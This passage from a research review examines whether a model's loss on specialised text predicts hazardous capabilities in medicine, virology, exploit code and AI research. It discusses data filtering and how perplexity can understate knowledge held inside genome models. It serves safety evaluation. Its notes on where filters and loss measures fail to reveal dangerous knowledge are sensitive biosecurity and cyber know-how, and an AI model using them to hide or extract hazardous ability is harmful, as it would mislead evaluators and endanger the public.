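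The slowdown also grew with model size, because extra compute lowered medical loss more slowly in the filtered models. Suppose that ordinary models have a medical loss of *aC*^−α and filtered ones a loss of *a′C*^−α′, with α′ smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\alpha'/\alpha}.$$

If α′ is half of α, training with 100 times the compute makes the slowdown 10 times as large. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a slowdown measured on small models will be the same for large ones.

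### Whether medical scores followed medical loss

Rathi and Radford tested only their 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions, because the smaller ones were too weak. After brief training on multiple-choice questions, all the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably change, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

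The filtered models also wrote worse answers to common health questions. Another AI model judged answers from models trained with token filtering correct 10 to 20 times less often than the ordinary model's (the text and a figure caption give different factors). When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the ordinary model described contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

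General ability cannot explain these results, since the filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on everything except medicine and, to a small extent, biology. Medical loss correctly predicts the direction of the change and, where the scores allow a comparison, the order of the methods. Token filtering raised medical loss more than document filtering did, and it also lowered scores more on MedQA-USMLE, the medical part of MMLU and the written answers.

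The size of the effect is harder to check, because once a model is guessing on the exams, a further rise in loss can't lower its score. A 30-fold slowdown gives the document-filtered model the same medical loss as an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by the square root of 30). Ordinary models of that size were too weak for the exams, so medical loss would predict a score near chance. A 7,000-fold slowdown would lead to much the same score.

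A stricter test would compare a large filtered model with a smaller ordinary model that has the same medical loss. If medical loss determines medical scores, the two should score about the same, even though the larger model has a lower general loss. If the larger model does better, general ability affects the scores in a way that medical loss doesn't capture. The test requires a smaller ordinary model that scores well above chance, and Rathi and Radford had none.

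Rathi and Radford also warn that loss overstates how well loss masking works, because this method acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. The model reads medical words throughout training but is never trained to predict them. It may learn to give them very low probabilities while still picking up something about their meaning from the surrounding text. Its medical loss would then make it seem to know less about medicine than it does. This is why they also used exams and written answers.

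The same problem could affect anyone who uses domain loss as a safety measure. A developer who trained a model to give low probabilities to virology terms could raise its virology loss without removing much of its knowledge of viruses.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tried to correct for this kind of exaggeration. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Their method directs what the model learns from those articles into a small reserved set of parameters, then sets these to zero after training. They compared this method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

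Setting parameters to zero can leave a model giving extremely low probabilities to certain words. Suppose it gives "enzyme" a probability of one in a million in every context. The loss on each occurrence is then 13.8 nats. A model that used only the word's frequency in biology articles might give it one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9 nats. A model that also used the meaning of the sentence might give it 0.3, for a loss of 1.2 nats. Only the difference between 6.9 and 1.2 reflects knowledge of biology.

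Calibrated loss removes most of the other gap. After training, Shilov and colleagues add one adjustable number to the model's score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, then choose these numbers to minimise

$$L_{\text{biology}} + 100 \times L_{\text{other}}.$$

The adjustment can make "enzyme" more likely overall but can't help the model work out which sentences the word belongs in. The weight of 100 prevents the adjustment from lowering biology loss by raising loss on other text. The filtered models were calibrated in the same way, so all the methods had the same chance to correct their word frequencies.

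They then checked whether a few tokens accounted for the increase. If average loss rises by 0.5, the loss on every token may have risen by 0.5, or the loss on one token in 40 may have risen by 20 while the model predicts the rest as well as before. The distribution of per-token losses shifted broadly towards moderately higher values, without a large group of extreme ones. The distribution does not show which tokens became harder to predict, so most of the increase could still have come from biological terms, as Roland and colleagues found for their specialised fields.

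Shilov and colleagues converted the losses into effective compute by training ordinary models of four sizes and fitting a separate curve for each kind of test text. They report the result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% of the compute, a 20-fold slowdown.

| Held-out articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Reserved parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
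| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Biology loss and general loss diverged most clearly with the weak filter. The filter raised biology loss to that of an ordinary model trained with a twentieth of the compute, but general loss improved slightly, to that of a model trained with 10% more compute. General loss improved because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the filtered model spent more of them on other subjects. An evaluator who knew only the filtered model's general loss would have expected it to be slightly better at biology than the ordinary model.

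Text on neighbouring subjects helped surprisingly little with biology. Removing medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment along with biology raised the biology penalty only from 95% to 96%, although it made the model much worse at those subjects. Wikipedia articles on neighbouring subjects may be a poor substitute for a field's own text, or the models may have been too small to learn how the subjects connect. Results for a second field, military and warfare, were very similar.

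The 99% penalty, like the figure of 7,000, relies on extrapolation. It corresponds to a 100-fold slowdown, but the largest ordinary model used only about 56 times the compute of the smallest.

Shilov and colleagues also converted loss into an amount of training text. In a smaller experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, they trained ordinary models on increasing amounts of Spanish and recorded each one's loss. They used their own method to train another model on data that included 144 million Spanish tokens not labelled as Spanish. Its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. An evaluator could express virology loss in the same way, as the amount of virology text an ordinary model would need to reach it.

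These experiments improve the measurement of domain loss, but they don't test whether it predicts success on tasks. Shilov and colleagues measured no task scores because their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge. They call loss a proxy that may not reflect what a model can do.

### Removing text related to biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* studies text closer to a real hazard, using much larger models. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, in a long main stage and a short final stage with more scientific text. It filtered out documents related to biological threats, using either a keyword list alone or a keyword list followed by a classifier that kept the documents it judged harmless.

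The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. For the results labeled "written-out answers" in the table, the model never saw the four options together. Instead, the researchers took the answer with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Guessing gives 25% on both hazardous-biology tests.

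| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, written-out answers | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
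| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models lost 6 to 9 points on the multiple-choice questions and about 10 to 12 on the written-out answers. The general average rose in three of them and hardly fell in the fourth. Some of these differences are noise. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, the filtered models scored between 47% and 54%. But scores on hazardous biology fell with every filter and on both kinds of question.

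The multiple-choice figures cover only 868 of the 1,273 questions. Three other language models had all answered the remaining 405 correctly from the options alone. Including those 405 would have made the filter look more effective. With the keyword filter in both stages, accuracy fell by about 13 points on the full set but by less than 9 on the 868.

The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They gave an ordinary and a filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched the keywords. Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap remained.

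*Deep Ignorance* gives its main results as accuracy scores and does not include among them the loss on held-out text about biological threats. Even when it uses the model's probabilities to rank written-out answers, it reports only the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first. The study shows that removing a field's text can lower hazardous knowledge while preserving general ability, but it does not show how much domain loss rose or whether the filter that raised it most also lowered scores most.

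Other researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply because the models are public. They would need to measure each model's loss on virology papers and on control papers from another field, all newer than the training data.

### Adding more of a field's text

Developers usually specialise a model by training it on general text first and then on text from one field. In specialised pretraining, they also mix a little of the field's text into the general text from the start. Researchers tested this in 2026 with models of 1 billion parameters on written music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They had about 300 million tokens of text from each field. This text, including repeats, made up at most 5% of the 200 billion training tokens, and at 5% the model trained on the same text about 33 times.

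The specialised and ordinary models had similar general loss at the end of pretraining. All of them were then trained further on the field's text until loss on held-out text from that field stopped improving. The table compares the models after this further training.

| Field | Reduction in domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Written music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer |
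| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer |

These differences are small because the ordinary models also trained on the field's text, but later. Scores still improved by up to 6 percentage points on mathematics problems and 4 on questions about music theory. A 1.5 or 2% reduction in domain loss can therefore accompany useful gains, but changing the tokenizer can produce a difference of about the same size.

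Model size alone would have predicted domain loss poorly. The specialised model reached a lower loss on proofs than an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. It closed 81% of the gap to that larger model on music and 23% on chemistry.

These experiments separate the effects of domain loss and general loss less cleanly than filtering does. The ordinary models had more to learn in the final training stage and lost more of their general ability during it. When the researchers measured scores, the specialised models had lower loss on both general and domain text, so either difference could have contributed to the gains. The researchers also reported the best score from several final training runs, and the specialised models did not score higher in every setting.

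Adding text did not always lower domain loss. With 10% of the training tokens from the music collection, held-out loss began to rise after roughly 50 to 70 billion tokens, although loss on the training copies kept falling. The researchers described held-out loss as the sum of two terms after *T* training tokens:

$$L_{\text{held-out}} = \bigl(A\,T^{-b} + C\bigr) + A'\,T^{\,b'}.$$

The part in brackets is the loss on the training copies, and the last term is the growing penalty from memorising them. With only 3 million tokens of music, even a share of 0.1% eventually did more harm than good. A developer with a small collection of virology papers could reach the same limit, and the loss on those same papers would not show it.

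### What carries over to hazardous fields

The effect probably goes in the same direction for hazardous knowledge. Results for medicine and for the threat-related biology in *Deep Ignorance* both matched what domain loss would predict, and the medical text that Rathi and Radford removed included virology. A model trained on much less text about a field than its general loss suggests will probably also answer fewer questions about that field correctly.

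The sizes of these slowdowns do not apply to text that is actually dangerous, which is far rarer than medical text. The document classifier labelled 18% of Rathi and Radford's training documents as medical. An ordinary small model learns little from very rare text, so removing it would raise domain loss less. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8 to 9% of documents, but much of that was probably harmless biology. In the researchers' own test, fewer than 60% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

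Rathi and Radford found that a slightly higher rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective, and that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They measured both effects by loss alone. If hazardous text behaves similarly, failing to filter out a small share of it could let domain loss fall substantially. General loss would not show this drop, which is a reason to measure domain loss directly.

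None of these experiments tested practical ability. Answering exam questions depends heavily on facts from the field's own text, whereas troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or writing an exploit also takes reasoning, planning and tool use. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text containing medical knowledge, which is not necessarily the text that most improves medical ability. These two kinds of text may differ especially widely in cybersecurity. A model that had never read an exploit would predict exploit code poorly, but it might still write an exploit using ordinary programming skill and a good understanding of how memory works. In that case, its high loss on exploit code would make it look safer than it is.

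The experiments also do not show what happens in larger models. Rathi and Radford say that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that pass a filter, which would reverse the trend they found in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. To learn how much a moderate change in domain loss matters, researchers would need to train models that score well above chance on hazardous tasks, vary the share of hazardous text in several steps, and report both losses with every score.

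## Loss measured on virus sequences, exploit code and AI research code

Most of the evidence so far comes from medicine, mathematics and ordinary code. Measurements on hazardous material are fewer, and the gaps differ by field. For viruses, researchers have measured loss and abilities in the same models, but those models process genetic sequences, not prose. For AI research, OpenAI has published a forecast of one model's loss on OpenAI's own code and, three years later, other models' success rates on research tasks. For exploit code, separate studies have measured loss and success at attacks in different models.

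### Models that read genomes

A genome model learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. DNA is a chain built from four chemical units called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a stretch of these letters, so its loss and perplexity are defined as they are for text.

The scale is different, though. A model that gave all four nucleotides equal probability would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, per nucleotide. Perplexities on genomes therefore lie in a narrow range, and a fall from 3.6 to 3.2 lowers the loss by only 0.17 bits per nucleotide. The choice of tokenizer matters here too. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists models whose tokens are single nucleotides, groups of six, or pieces of varying length.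 Six nucleotides can form 4⁶ = 4,096 different tokens, so a model that gave all of these equal probability would have a perplexity of 4,096 while predicting DNA exactly as well as a single-nucleotide model with a perplexity of 4. Dividing the total loss by the number of nucleotides removes the difference.

Evo 2 is a family of genome models that read one nucleotide at a time. Its training collection holds 8.8 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses, but they kept viruses that infect bacteria.

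The developers then used perplexity as one check on whether the exclusion had worked, since a model that has learned little about these viruses should predict their genomes poorly. They also tested how well Evo 2 ranked mutations in human viruses, and reported its poor results as evidence that it had learned little about them.

High perplexity alone cannot show how much the exclusion achieved, because some viruses are harder than others for any model to predict. Maiwald and colleagues found large differences between virus families even in a protein model trained on all of them. The model's loss was 1.05 nats on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and 1.64 on its next-best family. They also point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion, because no version was trained on the full data.

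### Perplexity, mutations and virulence

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduces BioRiskEval, which measures both domain loss and two outcomes that it might predict:

| Test | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence modelling | 10,247,388 sequences from human-infecting viruses, covering 1,795 species | Perplexity |
| Mutation effects | 156,178 mutants from 16 laboratory datasets | Rank correlation with the measured effects |
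| Virulence | 369 records of how deadly influenza A viruses were in mice | Correlation with the measured values |

The mutation test is closely tied to loss. Evolution has removed most variants that work badly, so a sequence to which a model gives a high probability is more likely to function. The score of a mutant sequence *x* with *N* nucleotides is its total log-probability:

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}) = -N \times \text{loss on } x.$$

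A model does well if the mutants with the highest scores are also the ones that worked best in the laboratory. But a lower loss does not guarantee a better ranking, as an invented example with three mutants of 1,000 nucleotides shows:

| Mutant | Laboratory rank | Score, model A | Score, model B | Score, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1,300 | −1,100 | −1,300 |
| Second | 2 | −1,302 | −1,102 | −1,301 |
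| Third | 3 | −1,301 | −1,101 | −1,302 |
| Average loss | | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model B predicts all three sequences much better than model A but ranks them no better. Model C has the same loss as model A and ranks them perfectly. The ranking depends on small differences between nearly identical sequences, and averaging the loss over whole genomes can hide them.

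BioRiskEval further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on virus sequences and repeated the tests. When this training included other species of the same genus (a group of closely related species), perplexity on a species left out of the training fell sharply and soon reached the level of harmless bacterial DNA of the kind Evo 2 had originally trained on. When a whole genus was left out, perplexity on it fell by about 20% in one virus family and did not fall significantly in another. Loss on viruses is therefore an average over groups whose losses can change independently, so evaluators have to choose sequences close to the viruses of concern.

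Mutation prediction improved as perplexity fell, as one would expect if domain loss indicates capability. The average rank correlation (ignoring its sign) rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included these viruses.

The other results fit less well. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, with the weights chosen to predict a measured outcome. A probe can reveal information in the activations that does not affect the model's output probabilities.

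| Ability | Evo 2 as released | After further training on viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, from output probabilities | 0.034 | 0.164 |
| Mutation effects, from a probe | 0.159 | Nearly unchanged |
| Virulence, from a probe | 0.46 | About 5% higher |

The probe on the released model predicted mutation effects about as well as the model's output probabilities did after further training, though the two tests used slightly different sets of mutants. The virulence probe also worked before further training, and a large drop in perplexity on influenza sequences barely improved it. The BioRiskEval researchers conclude that perplexity may not be a suitable proxy for the information about virulence inside the model.

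Anyone with access to Evo 2's parameters could get as much from its internal representations of these viruses as from a model trained further, even though its high perplexity suggested that it had little to offer on them. An evaluator who relied on perplexity would have underestimated the danger. Domain loss is therefore less informative about the safety of a model whose parameters are public than about the safety of one that people can use only through its outputs.

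The correlations are modest, however. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation in virulence. The test used 332 records, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.37 to 0.54 if the records are independent, but related strains are not. A 5% improvement is far too small to distinguish from chance. A somewhat larger one would be too, so the test might have missed a real benefit from lower perplexity. The 0.46 is also the highest correlation from any of the model's layers, and choosing the best layer inflates it slightly.

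Some of the probes' success may not depend on what Evo 2 learned about genomes. The researchers ran the same tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary language model that had not trained on nucleotide sequences. Based on the reported improvements over Llama, its correlations were about 0.10 for mutation effects and 0.26 for virulence, more than half of Evo 2's. A probe can perhaps predict a strain's virulence from that of similar strains, without any information about what makes a strain virulent. The researchers considered a related objection, that variation between genomes can inflate such results. They argue that this objection does not directly apply to predicting a continuous quantity from whole genomes, and that an ability to generalise across strains is worrying in itself.

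The study covers one model, and its virulence data come only from influenza A. It shows that one kind of biological ability can improve as domain loss falls while another hardly changes. The researchers say their results do not show a model capable of posing a real-world threat.

### Protein models with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues trained otherwise identical protein models with and without viral proteins, a comparison that is missing for Evo 2. Protein models work with amino acids, the units of proteins, instead of nucleotides. Besides the loss and mutation results, they tested whether a probe could identify which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. The table shows how leaving out viral proteins changed each measure on viral proteins.

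| Parameters | Loss | Contact prediction, in percentage points | Mutation prediction, in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Worse | No clear drop | No significant change |
| 150 million | Worse | −1.58 | No significant change |
| 650 million | Worse | −1.70 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | Worse | −2.80 | −0.124 |

Loss revealed the missing data in models that were too small for the mutation test to reveal it. This is some of the best evidence that domain loss can give a signal before an outcome measure does. However, it comes from comparing pairs of models of the same size, and an evaluator who follows a single model has no second model to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues also did not identify a level of loss at which mutation prediction begins to work.

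Model size alone would have been a poor guide to ability on viruses. From the smallest to the largest model trained on everything, the rank correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196. It rose by only 0.071 in the models trained without viral proteins, although both groups improved almost equally on other proteins (0.232 and 0.231). *ViroBench* (2026), which tests genome models on viral tasks, similarly found in preliminary results that training data enriched with viruses partly made up for a model's small size.

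The effects differed widely between virus families. In the model with 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss on viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. Mutation prediction on retroviruses fell by 0.342 across six datasets, which accounted for about half of the average drop over all 31 viral datasets. On the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018 across nine datasets. An evaluator who relied on average viral loss would therefore have greatly overestimated how much worse the model had become at influenza.

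The choice of viruses also determined whether loss recovered early enough to serve as a warning. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on viral proteins and recorded when each measure returned to the level of the unfiltered model. At 650 million parameters, loss on human-infecting viruses and influenza A had recovered by the first check. Mutation prediction recovered at about that point or somewhat later, followed by loss on the viruses classed as pathogens of concern. Loss on viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses took three to eight times as much further training to recover as mutation prediction did, too late to warn that the ability was returning.

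These recovery times come from a single training run per model, and Maiwald and colleagues measured performance only at wide intervals. The order of the middle two could easily change in another run, but the delay for viruses that infect bacteria is too long for the measurement intervals to explain.

### From sequences to virology papers

Sequence results support only limited conclusions about language models' loss on virology papers. Predicting a protein sequence and ranking its mutants are nearly the same task, since both use amino acid probabilities. Even so, loss was only loosely linked to success at ranking mutants. The link is probably weaker for prose, because predicting a paper's text is much less similar to finding out why a cell culture died.

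Viral sequences also share fewer patterns with the rest of the training data than virology papers do, because the papers are mostly ordinary English. When Maiwald and colleagues left certain virus families out of the 650-million-parameter model's training data, the effect was largely limited to those families. A language model trained without virology papers would probably still have more related knowledge, from medicine and molecular biology.

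The problem with averages seems likely to affect virology text too. A collection of virology papers includes epidemiology, vaccine trials, diagnostic methods and laboratory techniques. A model could improve on most of these and remain poor at the practical work that SecureBio's virology test measures, or improve at laboratory techniques without much change in its average loss. Measuring a separate loss for each kind of text would take little more compute than measuring one overall loss, because each model still has to process the collection only once.

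A language model can also contain knowledge of a subject despite a high loss on text about it. Rathi and Radford warned about this for models that received medical tokens as input but weren't trained to predict them, and the Evo 2 results are a second reason for caution. The mechanism may differ, since Evo 2 wasn't trained on most of the viruses in BioRiskEval and could have learned useful general features from other genomes. In either case, a high loss is not enough to show that a model lacks an ability.

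Genome models and language models pose different hazards. Evo 2, a genome model, cannot explain a laboratory procedure, and a language model that explains procedures well may predict viral genomes badly. Loss on sequences and loss on papers therefore cannot replace each other as indicators of danger.

### OpenAI's own code as test text

The nearest published equivalent to domain loss for AI research is loss on an AI developer's own code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on text derived from the company's internal codebase. OpenAI chose the codebase because it was large, convenient and absent from the training data. The report does not describe the codebase's contents, but they presumably include much of the code OpenAI used to train and run its models.

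OpenAI fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to models trained with the same methods and about 10,000 times less compute. Here *C* is training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and it was very accurate. This is strong evidence that developers can know a model's loss on a specialised text before the model exists, at least when the training recipe stays the same.

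OpenAI made a separate forecast for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It found that

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(\text{pass rate})\bigr] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where the average is over a set of problems and *α* and *k* are positive constants. This forecast used models with at least 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The report does not connect it to codebase loss, but solving the first equation for *C* and substituting gives

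$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(\text{pass rate})\bigr] = \alpha \left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{k/|b|}.$$

If *k* equals |*b*|, the average logarithm of the pass rate is a linear function of codebase loss, much like the relation Xuyang and colleagues found for ordinary code. If *k* is twice |*b*|, halving the removable part of the loss cuts the average logarithm to a quarter of its size. For example, a typical pass rate of 14% would rise to 61% (ln 0.14 is about −2, and ln 0.61 about −0.5).

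The substitution that produced the combined formula would make loss on any text, not just the codebase, look like a good predictor of programming success, as long as that loss falls smoothly with compute. The two forecasts are therefore no evidence that codebase loss adds predictive information beyond general loss.

The HumanEval forecast also had limits that matter more for hazardous tasks. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and made a forecast for each group. The forecasts were accurate except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method required every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is infinite. The method can therefore predict how fast an existing ability will grow, but not when a missing one will appear.

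### "Monorepo loss"

OpenAI was still using its codebase this way two years later. In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in 2025, staff described the codebase as their best held-out text. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes an imperfect transcript of the discussion, including a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

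OpenAI staff said that exams designed for people become less informative when a model has trained on most of the internet, so researchers instead measure how well the model compresses good text it has not seen. They added that if this text is too similar to the training data, a change that only helps the model memorise will look like an increase in intelligence. OpenAI therefore measured loss on its own codebase, which it knew was not on the internet.

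These remarks are evidence that people who train frontier models trust loss on specialised text, and that they valued this text largely because it was private. They don't provide evidence of added predictive value, because the staff used codebase loss to judge a model's general quality and didn't suggest that it predicted performance on AI research better than performance on other tasks. They also said that lower loss makes a model more intelligent in ways that are hard to pin down, whereas an evaluator needs to know which tasks improve.

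The codebase may also be a less stable benchmark now. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October 2026. Some of the newer code must therefore come from models, and models tend to predict text from closely related models well. Loss on recent code could thus fall partly because models wrote more of it. OpenAI could check this by measuring loss on older code written by people, provided it has kept that code out of training.

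### One loss and many research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives estimates of how often agents completed AI research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Tasks | Period | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
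| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run models and serve users | August to mid-October | 25% |

A single value of codebase loss cannot by itself predict success rates of both 79% and 25%. A 79% success rate is nearly four successes for every failure, and 25% is one success for every three failures, so the odds differ by a factor of about 11. Between March and October, the odds of success rose about threefold on tasks of two to four hours and three- to fourfold on longer ones, so the gap between the two kinds of task was much larger than the improvement over those seven months.

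The comparison is rough because the figures for monitoring and for serving code do not separate short tasks from long ones, and because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As they learn what agents do well, they may delegate more suitable tasks, or they may become more ambitious and delegate harder ones. For this reason, OpenAI cautions that the rise since March cannot be read as a change in ability alone.

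Even so, the pattern is evidence against a simple use of domain loss. Code for serving models probably resembles text in the codebase more closely than the monitoring of a training run does, yet agents succeeded far less often at writing it. A task is evidently not easy just because its output resembles the test text. An evaluator could still use codebase loss by fitting a separate curve for each kind of task, but each curve would need its own success data, and tasks that agents nearly always fail would provide few successes to fit.

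Some parts of AI research may be even harder to connect to loss on code. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They also said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Choosing a good experiment leaves few traces in a codebase, which mostly contains the code that people kept. Research notes, discarded experiments and internal discussions would probably be better test text for the ability to choose good experiments, and a developer has all of them.

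The outcome is also hard to define. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading if it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, whereas OpenAI counts tasks completed without intervention. A loss threshold that gives good warning under one definition could come too late under the other.

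OpenAI is nonetheless best placed to test codebase loss as a predictor, because it has private text, many models and records of delegated tasks. If it gave successive models the same tasks and published each base model's loss on its codebase and on ordinary text, outsiders could see whether adding codebase loss improves predictions of task success. The 2023 report forecasts loss but includes no research tasks, and the success rates were published without the models' losses.

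### Exploit code

Roland and colleagues measured loss on cybersecurity text using small experimental models, but attack tests such as ExploitGym require capable agents, so the two sets of results can't be combined to estimate how loss relates to success.

Results on ordinary code can substitute for some of the missing evidence. Across public models, lower loss on Python is associated with better programming scores, and OpenAI's forecast shows that loss on private code can be predictable over a 10,000-fold range of compute. Writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as writing other programs, so models with much lower loss on code are probably also better, on average, at writing exploits.

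Loss on exploit code adds information only if it predicts attacks better than loss on ordinary code from the same kinds of software, so a correlation with attacks is not enough. If models become better at exploitation mainly by improving at systems programming, loss on exploit code will add little information beyond loss on operating-system code.

Exploit code also contains strings that no model could predict from the surrounding text, such as memory addresses. Suppose a script of 2,000 bytes includes 40 arbitrary hexadecimal digits. Each digit has 16 equally likely values, so it takes 4 bits to encode, and all 40 take 160 bits. If a model's loss is 0.40 bits per byte on the other 1,960 bytes, its average over the whole script is 0.47. A second model with 10% lower loss on the predictable part has an average only 8% lower. The arbitrary digits add the same 160 bits to both models' totals,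 so they shrink the relative difference without changing the ranking. An evaluator can exclude such strings from the score, as long as the rule for choosing them does not depend on the model.

A test set of exploit code is more likely than OpenAI's private codebase to overlap with a model's training data. Security researchers publish write-ups of important vulnerabilities, and others copy them, explain them and build on them. A later model may predict an old exploit almost perfectly because it was trained on a dozen versions of it. The closest equivalent to OpenAI's private code would be reports that a security company has not yet published, with unpublished code from ordinary software as a control.

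The forecasting method that worked for HumanEval would be hard to use on exploits, because small models have to succeed occasionally for their pass rates to be estimated. If a model's chance of success is one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. That is affordable for a short Python function, but a CyberBinGym run cost $35.53, so 3,000 runs would cost more than $100,000 for a single task. Smaller models would need even more attempts because their pass rates would be lower, though each attempt would be cheaper.

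An evaluator could get around this by using partial credit, comparing success at each of ExploitBench's 16 steps with loss on exploit code, vulnerability reports and ordinary systems code. The separate steps matter because agents in CyberBinGym recovered the vulnerability far more often than they produced a working exploit. As in OpenAI's research tasks, one loss would have to predict abilities at very different stages. Loss on vulnerability reports might track a model's ability to recover vulnerabilities without indicating when it will produce working exploits.

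## From lower loss to success at a task

Predicting virology papers perfectly would require extensive knowledge of virology, so falling loss on such papers seems to show that a model is approaching expert ability. A precise version of this argument gives a level of loss at which a model should be competent, but a model could become dangerous long before reaching it. Two models with equal loss can also differ greatly in what they can do, because success often depends on a few tokens that barely affect the average loss. Even so, in experiments with chess and mathematics, pretraining loss predicted scores after reinforcement learning well. None of the experiments in this section involved hazardous tasks.

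### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to put an upper limit on the compute needed to train a model that matches human experts. Their method, which the research institute Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. The model's loss determines how much text the expert has to read to tell the two apart.

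A model's loss on human text is the irreducible loss plus an excess, *D*, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the probabilities that both the model and human authors would give to every token. The judge starts at even odds and updates them after each token. If a human wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the right answer by *D* per token on average. To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. Since the judge ends up wrong one time in ten, the average movement by the end is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.76. A human expert needs *s* times as much text as the ideal judge, so the expected number of tokens is

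$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{D}.$$

Barnett and Besiroglu call *k* the model's k-performance and *s* the slowdown. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains that halving the reducible loss doubles the time a judge needs.

Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is 5,600 tokens long. The next table shows how low the reducible loss must be, according to the formula, for an expert to need a whole paper. It also shows the training compute needed to reach that loss, relative to that of DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, as estimated with Epoch AI's version of a published scaling law. Under this law, Chinchilla's reducible loss is a little over 0.2.

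| Slowdown | Position in Epoch AI's estimates | Reducible loss needed (nats per token) | Compute relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 85th percentile | 0.091 | A few hundred times |
| 53 | Median | 0.017 | About 20 million times |
| 9.8 | 15th percentile | 0.003 | About a trillion times |

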